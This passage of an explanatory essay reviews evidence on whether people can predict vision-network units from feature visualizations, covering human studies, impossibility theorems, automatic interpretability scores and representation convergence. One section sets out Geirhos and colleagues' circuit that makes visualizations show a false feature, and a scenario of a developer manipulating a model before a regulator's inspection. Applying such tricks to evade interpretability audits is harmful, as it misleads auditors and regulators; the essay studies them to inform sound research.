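Every kind of reference image helped, and none was measurably better than the others. The two experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness or confusion about the task can't explain the low scores. The synthetic images provided some information about what mattered in a photograph, but ordinary photographs were just as useful, so there was no sign of the special advantage that Olah and colleagues had claimed for synthetic images.

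People can do better than chance here without any visualization because both copies come from the same photograph. Covering a dog will probably affect a unit more than covering the sky behind it, whatever the unit detects. Two of the four simple rules of this kind that were tested reached 63%: choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, and choosing the one in which the patch hid the more uniform area.

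The score for the main-object rule depends on how it is calculated. Three of the researchers judged which patch covered more of the main object, and a random choice replaced a judgement whenever one of them could not identify a main object. The average of their three separate scores was 63%. Their majority answer scored 70%, which is higher than the crowdworkers' average with any kind of visualization. The 63% is the fairer comparison, because a majority of three careful judges has an advantage over a single crowdworker. Even so, visualizations beat it by only about 4 or 5 points, although the rule uses no information about the unit.

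Accuracy also varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For most units, it was close to chance or just above it. A few were much easier, including one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern. For one unit near the start of the network, people did clearly worse than chance, so something was misleading them. Scores for most units were similar in all five conditions, which suggests that difficulty depended more on the units and photographs than on the kind of reference image. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two patches differed more in their effect on the activation.

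Participants often disagreed with each other. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Average kappa was at most 0.40. If both answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.40 means that two people give the same answer in 70% of trials. People who saw synthetic images agreed with each other relatively little. The researchers suggest that photographs are more familiar, so viewers are more likely to notice the same things in them.

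Participants' answers agreed most closely with the rule of choosing the copy whose patch hid the less eye-catching area. This fits the idea that people relied partly on general expectations about what matters in a picture, even when they had reference images.

### Better than chance, or better than no visualization?

In these experiments, accuracy above 50% shows that people can predict something about the unit, but only a comparison with people who saw no reference images shows how much the visualizations helped. The results of the two comparisons can differ greatly.

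| Experiment and reference images | Accuracy | Points above 50% | Points above no reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first laboratory experiment, synthetic | 82% | 32 | About 32 |
| The same, natural | 92% | 42 | About 42 |
| Two photographs, second laboratory experiment, synthetic | 72% | 22 | Not measured |
| The same, natural | 91% | 41 | Not measured |
| Two photographs, crowdworkers, synthetic | 65% | 15 | Not measured |
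| The same, natural | 84% | 34 | Not measured |
| Covered photographs, synthetic | 67–68% | 17–18 | 7–8 |
| Covered photographs, other visualizations | 66–67% | 16–17 | 6–7 |

In the first laboratory experiment, the two gains are almost the same because people without reference images could only guess which of two unrelated photographs an unknown unit prefers. In the experiment with covered photographs, people without visualizations still achieved more than half of the apparent success. The remaining gain of 7 or 8 points has a combined margin of error, across the two groups, of about 5 points either way, so the true benefit could be anywhere from 2 or 3 points to 12 or 13.

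The gains in the two tasks can't be compared directly, because the second task was harder. In the first, the query photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range and often had completely different contents. In the second, they were two versions of one photograph, and in some cases the patches had similar effects or even overlapped. A small gain in the second task may therefore take as much understanding as a large gain in the first.

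Another complication with the first task is that participants can choose the right answer without knowing what excites the unit. Several told Borowski and colleagues that they had used the weakly activating reference images to rule out one of the answers. For example, if those images show corn and one of the query photographs does too, a participant can reject that photograph and get the right answer.

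Colin and colleagues tested how well people could do with this strategy. They used two networks from an earlier comparison of nine models. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range. These mid-range photographs give little or no information about what the unit prefers, so people who relied only on them should have scored 50%. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50 scored 60.0%, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32 scored 53.6%.

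The original scores put ResNet-50 ahead, 83% to 80%, but its gain over the new baseline is smaller, about 23 points compared with 26. A difference of a few points between two networks may therefore reflect how easy it is to eliminate an answer more than how well people understand the units.

What people learn by elimination should count when judging whether the whole set of images helps them make predictions, since the weakly activating images are part of the explanation, but not when judging whether they understand what activates the unit. With a single strongly activating image, people had nothing to eliminate with, and they still scored 64% or 65% when that image was synthetic. So they did learn something from the strongly activating image itself, though much less than one would infer from the 82%.

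### What has followed

The experiments from 2020 and 2021 are old for this field. Recent studies use different visualizations, networks and questions, and few test synthetic images by themselves.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) introduces a method that steers synthetic images towards the internal activity that real photographs produce. In its evaluation, 42 people predicted the effects of changes such as covering part of an image, following an earlier protocol. For nine randomly selected inner units of ResNet50, their accuracy was 95.2% with the new method, 88.9% with a 2023 method that constrains the image's frequency content, and 87.3% with the standard method from 2017.

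The 87.3% is well above the 67% or 68% that much the same method had given in 2021. The network, the units and the photographs were all different, and any of these could have made the questions easier. Görgün and colleagues give no score for people who saw no visualization, so we can't tell how much of the 87.3% came from the images. The comparison between methods is more informative, but the sample is small. The percentages fit 126 answers per method, which would mean the best and worst methods differ by ten answers.

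They also ran a separate study in which 58 people rated visualizations and described some of them in their own words. The descriptions matched the true category much more closely when the visualizations came from the new method. This part of the study used output units, which Gale and colleagues found easiest to name.

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) provides a different kind of baseline, using only photographs. Participants saw 24 photographs from one end of a channel's range and chose which of two other groups matched them, one from the same end and one from the opposite end. They were right 96% of the time for a network trained in the usual way on labelled images, 87% for one that had learned from 10,000 unlabelled images, and still 68% for an untrained network.

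An untrained network has learned nothing about dogs or butterflies, but its channels still sort photographs in ways people can partly recognize. A score of 68% in this kind of matching task is therefore no evidence that a channel has learned a meaningful feature. Similar scores in other tasks also call for caution, though the 68% figure doesn't carry over to tasks with different images and questions.

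Researchers studying sparse autoencoders have started to replace the forced-choice test. After finding that people could pass it by elimination, Colin and colleagues used a pointing task and a description task instead. In the pointing task, participants studied the images and heat maps for a feature, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. A click scored 50 if it landed on a spot with average activity for that photograph, and 100 if it landed on the most active spot.

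The 377 participants whose answers counted in the two tasks judged features from six vision transformers, a newer type of network than Inception V1. The typical pointing score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for a conventional classifier of the same size class. People can often locate a feature in a new picture, then, which requires more than choosing between two extremes. But every participant saw the explanation, and a score of 50 doesn't represent how well people would do without it. Someone who always clicked on the most prominent object might well score above 50, just as people in the 2021 experiment did better than chance by paying attention to the main object.

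In the other task, participants described each feature in a sentence and rated their confidence. The researchers used a separate model to measure how well the descriptions matched the most active parts of the photographs. Confidence predicted performance poorly. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest pointing score and the second-lowest score for descriptions.

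Other studies of sparse autoencoders test prediction less directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), crowdworkers answered 1,000 questions comparing the images that activate different neurons. Their answers agreed with an automatic score of how similar each neuron's images were in 55.7% of cases when the two neurons' scores were nearly equal, and in 93.5% when they were far apart. This shows that the score largely matches people's judgements of similarity, but not that people could predict how a neuron would respond to a new image.

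The usual automatic measures cannot easily replace human participants either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compared several standard measures of sparse autoencoders in vision models, including how few features are active at once and how similar a feature's images are. It added a test in which a language model reads an explanation of a feature and predicts how active the feature will be in each part of an image, much as a human participant might. The standard measures did not correlate with this test or with one another, so a feature that looks interpretable on one measure may not on another.

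## Why the theorems and the human results are consistent

The 82% accuracy that people reached with synthetic images seems to contradict Theorem 2. The apparent contradiction comes from an argument like this:

1. For every decoder and every non-constant function, there is another function with the same visualization for which the decoder puts at least one image on the wrong side of the midpoint.
2. A person who makes predictions from a visualization is a decoder.
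3. Therefore people can't predict units from their visualizations.
4. In experiments, people did.

The mistake is in step 3. The theorem rules out only a decoder that is right about every image for every function that shares some visualization. The function that defeats a decoder may be one that no trained network contains, and the image may be one that nobody would show a network. The experiments measured only average accuracy on trained units and extreme photographs, and the theorem doesn't cover those particular units and photographs.

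Geirhos and colleagues explain that they could not have proved a much stronger result, such as that decoders fail on every image. Any continuous function takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so a decoder that always predicts the midpoint is exactly right about at least one image.

The choice of task also matters. Theorem 2 covers functions that only rise as a single grey pixel gets brighter, so no viewer can always tell whether an image's activation is above or below the midpoint. But a viewer asked which of two images has the higher activation can pick the brighter one, and will always be right if the activations differ. This is harder with many pixels, because one image can be brighter in some places and darker in others.

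### Does success on one unit require failure on another?

Geirhos and colleagues also conclude that the forced-choice experiments do not contradict the theorems. A viewer's way of reading visualizations may happen to give correct predictions for a particular unit. But for each such unit, another function has the same visualization, and her predictions for it are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues add that an observer well above chance on one would be "significantly below chance in the other case".

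The theorems do not prove that last claim. Theorem 2 guarantees an error on only one image, so a very high score is still possible. The simple brightness rule is right 85% of the time on function A and is equally accurate on function B.

Whether the lack of a guarantee makes viewers less accurate depends on which functions are possible. If there are no restrictions, the loss of accuracy can be as large as Geirhos and colleagues suggest. For any function f with one minimum and one maximum, we can construct a new function that has the same activations as f at those two images and equals f_min + f_max − f(x) everywhere else. The new function has the same visualization but ranks all other images in reverse order. The query photographs from the two ends of the range swap roles, so a viewer who was right in 82% of trials on f would give the same answers and score 18%.

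A large enough network can approximate this function, with a narrow spike at the old maximum. But an ordinary search starts from noise and follows the slope, which now leads elsewhere, so it would probably miss the spike. The two functions would then get different visualizations in practice, and the viewer could tell the functions apart.

Geirhos and colleagues found a way around this problem when they set out to fool the method. Suppose unit D of Inception V1 responds to doughnuts and unit F to feathers. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for feature visualizations, including unfinished ones, and added a unit

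A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k),

where k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. For a visualization, the second term is zero and A equals D. The search therefore produces a doughnut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs. When they used this circuit to shuffle the visualizations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

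A second method gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy. The method adds a term that is zero for photographs and becomes nonzero only at the much higher activations that optimization reaches.

A viewer who sees a doughnut and has to predict a feather unit would probably score about 50%, since doughnuts have little to do with feathers. But replacing F with k − D in the circuit produces a full reversal. The new unit equals D on visualizations and k − D on photographs, so it responds more strongly to whichever photograph activates D less. People can therefore build the worst counterpart into a working network, but nothing shows that ordinary training does so. Because the training set contains no synthetic images, it is not obvious why training would create such a switch or how it would prevent one.

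Two functions that only rise as pixels get brighter can't rank all pairs of images in opposite orders, because neither can rank an image lower than another if it is at least as bright at every pixel. The earlier two-pixel units, one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with those weights swapped, rank about 43% of random pairs in opposite orders. Someone who read one unit perfectly would therefore still be right about 57% of pairs for the other. If pixel values vary independently, Harris's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that two rising functions can't disagree about more than half of all pairs. A perfect reader of one may then drop to chance on the other, but no lower. Theorem 2 applies to these functions too, so it can't imply that reading one function perfectly means doing worse than chance on another.

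### Are there units that people systematically misread?

If trained networks contained many reversed units, people should score far below 50% on them. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel looked for the units that are hardest to predict. They developed the Machine Interpretability Score, an automatic estimate of how well people would do at the forced-choice task for a given unit. A program uses a model tuned to human judgements of similarity to measure how similar each query photograph looks to the reference images, then converts the result into a probability of choosing correctly. The score is the average of this probability over 20 trials. For units that people had already judged, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human answers allows.

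They then selected the 42 lowest-scoring untested units in GoogLeNet and another 42 in ResNet-50. These units had average scores of 63% and 59%, and new participants did about as well as predicted. So people did better than chance on average, even on units selected to be as difficult as possible.

This is weak evidence about synthetic images, because the reference images were photographs. The strongly activating photographs came from the same end of the unit's activation range as the correct answer, so they were unlikely to lead people to the wrong answer, but a synthetic image might.

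The results with synthetic images are limited but don't suggest that reversed units are common. The lowest result for any unit in the first laboratory experiment, four correct answers out of ten, could easily have come from guessing. People clearly misread one unit in the experiment with covered photographs, but the kind of reference image made little difference there, so the visualization may not have caused the errors.

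### What an average of 82% can hide

You can learn little about individual units from an average. Here are three imaginary networks in which viewers are right 82% of the time. The last column applies if viewers make their errors independently and answer by majority vote.

| How well viewers read the units | One viewer | Majority of three viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 82% accuracy on every unit | 82% | 91% |
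| Perfect on 64% of units, chance on 36% | 82% | 82% |
| Perfect on 82% of units, always wrong on 18% | 82% | 82% |

In the first network, every visualization is a decent guide, and extra viewers correct some of the mistakes. In the other two, extra viewers don't help, because all the errors come from units whose visualizations are useless or misleading.

The first laboratory experiment rules out the network with reversed units. In that network, about eight of the 45 units would have received no correct answers, but every unit received at least four. The experiment doesn't clearly favour either of the other two networks. If people had been 82% accurate on every unit, there would have been about a 15% chance of at least one unit receiving four or fewer correct answers. If people had been at chance on 36% of the units, there would have been only about a 5% chance of every unit receiving at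 least four. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases.

Larger studies have better data on individual units, but their main results are averages. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the error bars in their comparison of nine networks show the uncertainty of each average, not the spread between units. They collected 30 answers per unit, so a unit's score of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. They also chose a layer at random before choosing a unit from it, which gives units in small layers more weight than they would have in an average over all units. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units this way would take about 210,000 answers, more than the 130,000 they collected for all nine networks.

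Because the score is automatic, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel could compute it for every unit they wanted to examine, more than 70 million in 835 networks, again with photographs as reference images. Network averages ranged from about 80% to 91%. Most of the 15 networks whose scores they plotted in detail had a single cluster of units with a tail of lower scores. The networks with the greatest variability had a main cluster much like that of the other networks and a smaller one only slightly above 50%. So some real networks resemble the mixture of readable and unreadable units, at least when the explanations are photographs.

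A viewer can't tell from a visualization whether a unit is readable, because a readable unit and an unreadable one can share the same visualization. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that they knew of no way for an observer to find out in advance whether a unit is aligned with her expectations. The automatic score now provides a partial way, since the units it rated easiest, with an average score of 99%, were significantly easier for people than random units. But computing the score requires the photographs that activate the unit most and least, which the visualization doesn't contain.

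This matters little to someone exploring a network, since a misleading image wastes only one test. It matters more to an auditor who wants to confirm that no unit responds to, say, a person's gender, because a single misread unit could be one that does. If 36% of units are unreadable, the chance that 20 randomly chosen units are all readable is about 1 in 7,500.

The average becomes even less useful if the developer has something to hide. An accuracy figure for ordinary networks applies only if nobody chose the units to deceive the viewer. Geirhos and colleagues describe a company that manipulates its model before a regulator inspects it, and in that case the worst function that fits the visualization may well be the real one. They accept that most developers have good intentions and that a known trick would be easy to detect, but they expect people would then invent new ones, as happened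 with adversarial examples.

### The comparison with no-free-lunch theorems

Geirhos and colleagues say their result is, in spirit, a case of "no free lunch" for feature visualization. No-free-lunch theorems are about algorithms that learn from examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two versions in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*. In the first, every learner does badly on some task that another learner would do perfectly. In the second, every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible two-way classification tasks.

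Theorem 2 is like the version about a single bad task. The claim that viewers' successes on some functions must be offset by failures on others is closer to the version about averages, and it needs the extra assumption that all functions count equally.

Under that assumption, the claim is correct. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a no-free-lunch theorem by counting the functions that fit the observed data, and the same method works for the forced-choice task. Suppose there are ten images and a visualization reveals which has the highest activation and which has the lowest. The other eight can come in 40,320 different orders, and for any two of them, exactly half of these orders put the first image above the second. Any rule a viewer uses will therefore be right half the time on average across these orders, so a rule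 that does better than that on some orders must do worse on others.

Experience would not help her either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if every sequence of problems is equally likely, even complete knowledge of earlier problems gives no information about the next one. After studying hundreds of units, she would still be guessing about a new one. Likewise, if an evolving population starts with every possible behaviour in equal numbers, the survivors of three tests do no better than chance on the fourth. Successful prediction always requires an initial bias towards certain functions.

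The experiments can estimate average accuracy within a network without this kind of bias, because a random sample of the network's units is informative about the rest, whatever functions they compute. But applying the result to a new network requires assuming that its units are similar.

Goldblum and colleagues reject the idea that all problems count equally. Almost all data drawn uniformly at random cannot be compressed. For example, fewer than one in a million random strings of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real data is much easier to compress. They used trained networks to compress the labels of several datasets, since a label that a network predicts confidently takes little space to store. Even counting the space for the network itself, the labels of two standard image collections took up far less room than random labels would have. Networks designed for images also did well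 on tables of data such as airline delays, which suggests that quite different problems share some structure. They write that no-free-lunch theorems are "not directly" relevant to building real models.

Their argument is a convincing objection to the uniform average, and it removes the reason to expect people's successes to be matched by an equal number of failures. But it doesn't show that people should succeed. Functions A and B are both extremely simple, and one is a shifted version of the other, so a general preference for simple functions gives a viewer no reason to choose between them.

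Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, raise a related objection to explanations of why neural networks make good predictions on new data. Many of these explanations appeal to a preference for simple models, but Sterkenburg et al. know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to good predictions. How simple a model is also depends on the language used to describe it. They also object to claiming that the world itself is simple and citing the success of machine learning as evidence, because that success is what needed explaining. Similarly, people's scores show that trained units are not a uniform sample of all possible functions, but it would be circular to explain the scores by saying that trained units are unusually easy to read.

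Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples belong to a large family of similar functions within the space of all functions. However, these functions can still be rare among those that training produces.

Any account of people's success must explain why aligned units are common enough that what people expect from a visualization usually matches how the unit responds to photographs. It should also explain why some units are much harder to interpret than others in the same network.

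## Do people and networks respond to the same image features?

People may be able to pass the forced-choice test without working out how a unit sorts photographs, by picking the query photograph that looks more like the strongly activating reference images. This works whenever the unit sorts photographs roughly as a person would sort them by appearance.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel provided a good test of this possibility when they developed the Machine Interpretability Score. They built it from a measure of how similar two pictures look and intended it as a cheap substitute for human participants.

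### A program that only compares pictures

The program takes the same test as a person. It uses DreamSim, a model that passes two images through several vision networks and compares the results by cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. DreamSim's developers tuned it to match human judgements of how alike images look.

Call the two sets of reference images E⁺ (strongly activating) and E⁻ (weakly activating), and the two query images q⁺ (the correct answer) and q⁻. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query image q and the images in a set E. The program computes

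Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

for both query images. A positive value means that the image looks more like the strongly activating set. The probability that the program chooses correctly is then

p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 50% and large positive numbers to nearly 100%. The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different images.

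The published α of 0.16 can't be right if the formula is taken literally. The part in square brackets can never exceed 4, so p could never exceed about 65%, yet the easiest units have an average score of 99%. The reported scores make sense if the program divides by 0.16 instead, which is the same as setting α to 6.25. The following example assumes this.

Suppose a unit responds to stripes, the correct query photograph shows a zebra and the other one shows a beach. The similarities are invented.

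| Query photograph | Average similarity to strongly activating images | Average similarity to weakly activating images | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Beach | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The difference between the two values of Δ is 0.30. Multiplying this by 6.25 gives 1.875, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 87%.

The program would do just as well if the zebra looked equally similar to both sets (Δ = 0) and the beach looked much more like the weakly activating set (Δ = −0.30). So it can succeed by elimination, as some human participants did.

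### How well the score predicts human accuracy

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared the score with human accuracy on 767 units from nine networks, using photographs as reference images. The correlation was 0.80. They simulated new sets of 30 answers per unit and estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because the human answers are noisy.

They fitted only one value, α, to the human data and used 5% of the units to do it, so there was little risk that they had tailored the score to the results. The similarity of the pictures predicted human accuracy better than properties of the units themselves, such as how rarely a unit activates. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested such properties in the earlier study that collected these answers and found no meaningful relationship with accuracy.

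The correlation between the networks' average scores was even higher, at 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a measure can rank networks almost perfectly and still be a mediocre guide to individual units. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, both again gave correlations of about 0.98 across networks, but only about 0.5 and 0.7 across units.

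DreamSim's advantage over the older measures might come from its tuning on human judgements or from its use of newer networks trained on more data. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

In the follow-up experiment on the hardest units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the researchers made their predictions before collecting any answers. The 236 participants also judged the 42 highest-scoring untested units in each network. Human accuracy was close to the predicted values in both groups, and the correlation across the new units was 0.85. (Choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.80.)

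The program is told only which pictures belong to which set, and has no access to the unit's weights or the layers that feed into it. Since it can still predict which units people will find easy, high human accuracy is evidence that a unit's strongly activating photographs look more like one another than like its weakly activating ones. It is not evidence that people know how the unit works.

This doesn't prove that people solve the task by comparing overall similarity. A participant might form an explicit hypothesis, such as "this unit responds to stripes", and still do well on the same units as the program. People and the program could also do poorly on the same units but make their mistakes on different trials. The human dataset includes every individual choice, with a confidence rating and reaction time, so it may be possible to check whether the mistakes coincide.

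### Does the same account work for synthetic images?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs. In an appendix, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied the score to feature visualizations without changing any settings. It correlated with human accuracy at 0.95 across networks, but they gave no figure for individual units. With photographs, LPIPS reached 0.98 across networks but did poorly on individual units, so the 0.95 is weak evidence on whether similarity explains which synthetic images people can use.

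The earlier experiments give some indirect support to the idea that people match pictures by appearance. If they do, photographs should be better reference images than synthetic ones, because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues found this, to their surprise. Reference images should also help much less when the two query images are copies of the same photograph with different parts covered, since both copies look about equally similar to any reference image. In the experiment that used such copies, visualizations improved accuracy by only 6 to 8 points, but the task was also harder in other ways, which may also explain the small gain.

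### A unit that responds to something invisible

Success at matching can be a very poor measure of knowledge of the unit. For example, a hypothetical unit might respond only to a checkerboard pattern too faint for anyone to see, in which neighbouring pixels differ by one brightness level out of 256.

Suppose that one camera model leaves this checkerboard pattern in its pictures, and that everyone who contributed pictures from that camera was photographing boats. The strongly activating reference photographs and the correct query photograph would then all show boats. People and the similarity program would both score close to 100%, and people would probably conclude that the unit detects boats. But if someone filtered the checkerboard out of a boat photograph, the activation would collapse, and people would still expect it to be high.

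Now suppose that photographers used the same camera for every kind of subject. The strongly activating photographs would then have nothing visible in common, so viewers could only guess. The unit would still give the same activation for any possible image, and only the set of photographs would have changed. A forced-choice score therefore depends on the photographs and the viewers as well as the unit, and it can change a lot even if the unit doesn't.

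An unrestricted search for a synthetic image would amplify the checkerboard until it became visible, showing the viewer the real cause of the activation. But she still couldn't use the checkerboard to choose between photographs of a boat and a tree, because it would be too faint to see in them. The usual penalties on fine detail might also remove it from the synthetic image. In this example, viewers would therefore do much better on the forced-choice test with natural exemplars, even though those exemplars would suggest the wrong explanation.

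### Why might networks and people agree?

The similarity account needs an explanation of why a network trained to label photographs would group them in a way that looks sensible to people.

One proposal is that the structure of the world leads all capable systems towards similar representations. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes for that input, usually all the activations in one layer. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that the representations of different networks are converging as the networks improve. They compared 78 vision models and found that the representations of models that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than those of weaker models.

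Huh and colleagues' main measure lists each item's nearest neighbours according to each of two networks and computes the share that appears in both lists. They also applied it to pairs of vision and language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per item, that is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours. This is far above the average of about 0.1 expected by chance for the roughly 1,000 items in this kind of test, but most of the neighbours still differ. The researchers say they don't know whether to regard 0.16 as strong or weak agreement.

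They suggest several causes. Fewer representations work for a network that has to perform many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training may favour simple solutions. They also suggest that researchers may prefer systems that resemble people and keep developing those, which would partly explain why networks agree with people.

#### A mathematical argument for convergence

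Huh and colleagues support their proposal with a proof about an idealized world. The world consists of a sequence of separate events, and a sensor turns each event into an observation such as a picture or a caption. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. With enough data and a suitable network, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

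log( P(a | b) / P(a) ),

where P(a) is how often a occurs overall and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. If gulls appear in 5% of all observations but in 20% of those near an observation of the sea, it equals log 4, or about 1.4. If gulls were no more common near the sea than elsewhere, it would be 0.

Suppose that each event has exactly one picture and one caption, and that each picture and each caption belongs to exactly one event. The pictures of any two events then occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A network trained on the pictures and another trained on the captions will therefore learn the same similarities, which reflect the events behind the data.

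Real photographs break the assumption that no information is lost, because many different scenes can produce the same picture, and a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only without such loss. They tested the idea on colours, using how often colours occur together in small photographs and in text. Both sources produced roughly the same arrangement of colours, which resembled the way people perceive them. This supports the similarity account, because the arrangement emerged from data without any human ratings of which colours are alike. But colour is much simpler than the contents of a photograph.

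This proof also doesn't show that single units are easy to read, because it concerns similarities between whole representations, and many different sets of units can produce the same similarities. For example, suppose a layer has one unit for fur and one for wheels, with activations F and W. Replacing them with units that compute (F + W)/√2 and (F − W)/√2 only rotates the representation, so the distance between any two photographs stays the same. But the first new unit responds to both dogs and cars. The similarities in a network could therefore match a person's perfectly even if its individual units were hard to read.

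Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dravid and others that found individual neurons that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. The similarity account depends on such neurons, but the proof doesn't explain them.

#### What exactly converges?

The strongest criticism of the convergence evidence comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which showed that common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity. Some measures rise with the number of values in each representation. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

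To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, recorded the resulting scores as a baseline, and counted only the part of a real score above it. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a popular measure that compares all pairwise similarities at once. For the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

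You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the agreement isn't only local. They connected all the items in a representation with the shortest possible total length of links, then counted the links that two networks had in common. More capable networks shared more links, even after the same correction. The trend flattened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. (Their network of links isn't purely global, because it always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour.)

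This dispute barely weakens the similarity account. A participant in the forced-choice task only has to judge which photograph looks more like the reference images, not by how much, and both analyses still find agreement about which items belong together. However, both studies compared vision models with language models, not with people. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the evidence for convergence is overwhelming, but that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

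### What networks share is easier for people to read

The most direct evidence about people comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models. For each model, they computed how similar every pair of photographs was in the next-to-last layer, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a number that is zero or positive, so people can inspect a dimension by looking at the photographs with the highest numbers, much as they would inspect a unit.

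For each dimension, the researchers measured how consistently a matching dimension appeared in the other 161 models. They then showed crowdworkers the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked whether the photographs had an object, a concept or a visual appearance in common. The workers found 78% of the dimensions least shared across models uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most widely shared.

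The more widely shared dimensions also agreed better with human judgements of similarity. In a separate dataset, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of these choices on average, and the other half predicted 37%. Guessing would give 33%, so neither half predicts people's choices well. Mahner and colleagues also cite earlier work, including a 2025 study by Chen and Bonner, which found that what networks have in common matches activity in the human visual cortex better than what is specific to one network.

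These findings help explain why some parts of a network are much easier to read than others. Most models had some dimensions that were widely shared and others that were nearly unique to them. Removing a nearly unique dimension damaged the account of a model's similarities about as much as removing a shared one, so a large part of what a network represents may be hard for people to recognize.

However, the dimensions are not single neurons, which Mahner and colleagues avoided because there is no standard way to match them across models. The method also forces the dimensions to be non-negative, partly to make them easier to interpret. The researchers point out that their models were mostly built for tasks people find useful and that their photographs show everyday objects. Agreement could be lower for images that matter less to people. Architecture, model size and the amount of training data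 did not explain how many shared dimensions a model had.

### Model metamers

The agreement between people and networks about photographs does not extend to all images. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for pictures that look different to people but produce nearly the same response in a network. They recorded a network's activations at one stage for a photograph, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. The resulting image is called a model metamer. The method resembles activation maximization, but it tries to match a photograph's activations instead of making one activation as high as possible.

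If a network ignored only the details that people also ignore, a metamer made from a photograph of a dog would still look like a dog. People sorted metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They did well on metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell nearly to chance on those from the last stages of all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise, yet the networks still classified them the same way as the original photographs.

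Feather and colleagues then looked for the cause of the mismatch. Networks trained without category labels and networks trained to rely less on texture had the same problem. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images correctly despite small changes chosen to cause errors, made the metamers easier to recognize, but they were still much harder to recognize than photographs. Resistance to such changes could not alone explain the improvement, because two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, yet people recognized the metamers of one much more often.

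The researchers also showed metamers from one network to other networks. When other networks failed to recognize a metamer, people usually failed too. People and most networks therefore don't recognize these images as dogs, and the network that produced them is the exception. This fits well with Mahner and colleagues' findings on dimensions, although the two studies used very different methods.

People can be highly accurate in the forced-choice task even if a network has metamers, because the task's query images are always photographs. A unit can rank photographs much as people would and also respond strongly to noise that no person would group with them.

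A metamer from a late layer could easily appear as a reference image, though. It matches the activity of the whole layer, so every unit there has about the same activation for the noise-like image as for the photograph. Searching for high activations alone doesn't favour recognizable images over unrecognizable ones. Feather and colleagues tested a common remedy from feature visualization, a penalty that favours smooth images. For a standard AlexNet, it made the metamers easier to recognize, but they were still much harder to recognize than photographs.

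## Do data and training produce functions that are easier to read?

Units that viewers misread may be rare in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues left open whether training on ImageNet leads more often to functions that viewers read correctly, and whether stochastic gradient descent does. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. If the answer to either question is yes, people could read units correctly even where they and the network respond to different features.

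An argument for yes goes like this:

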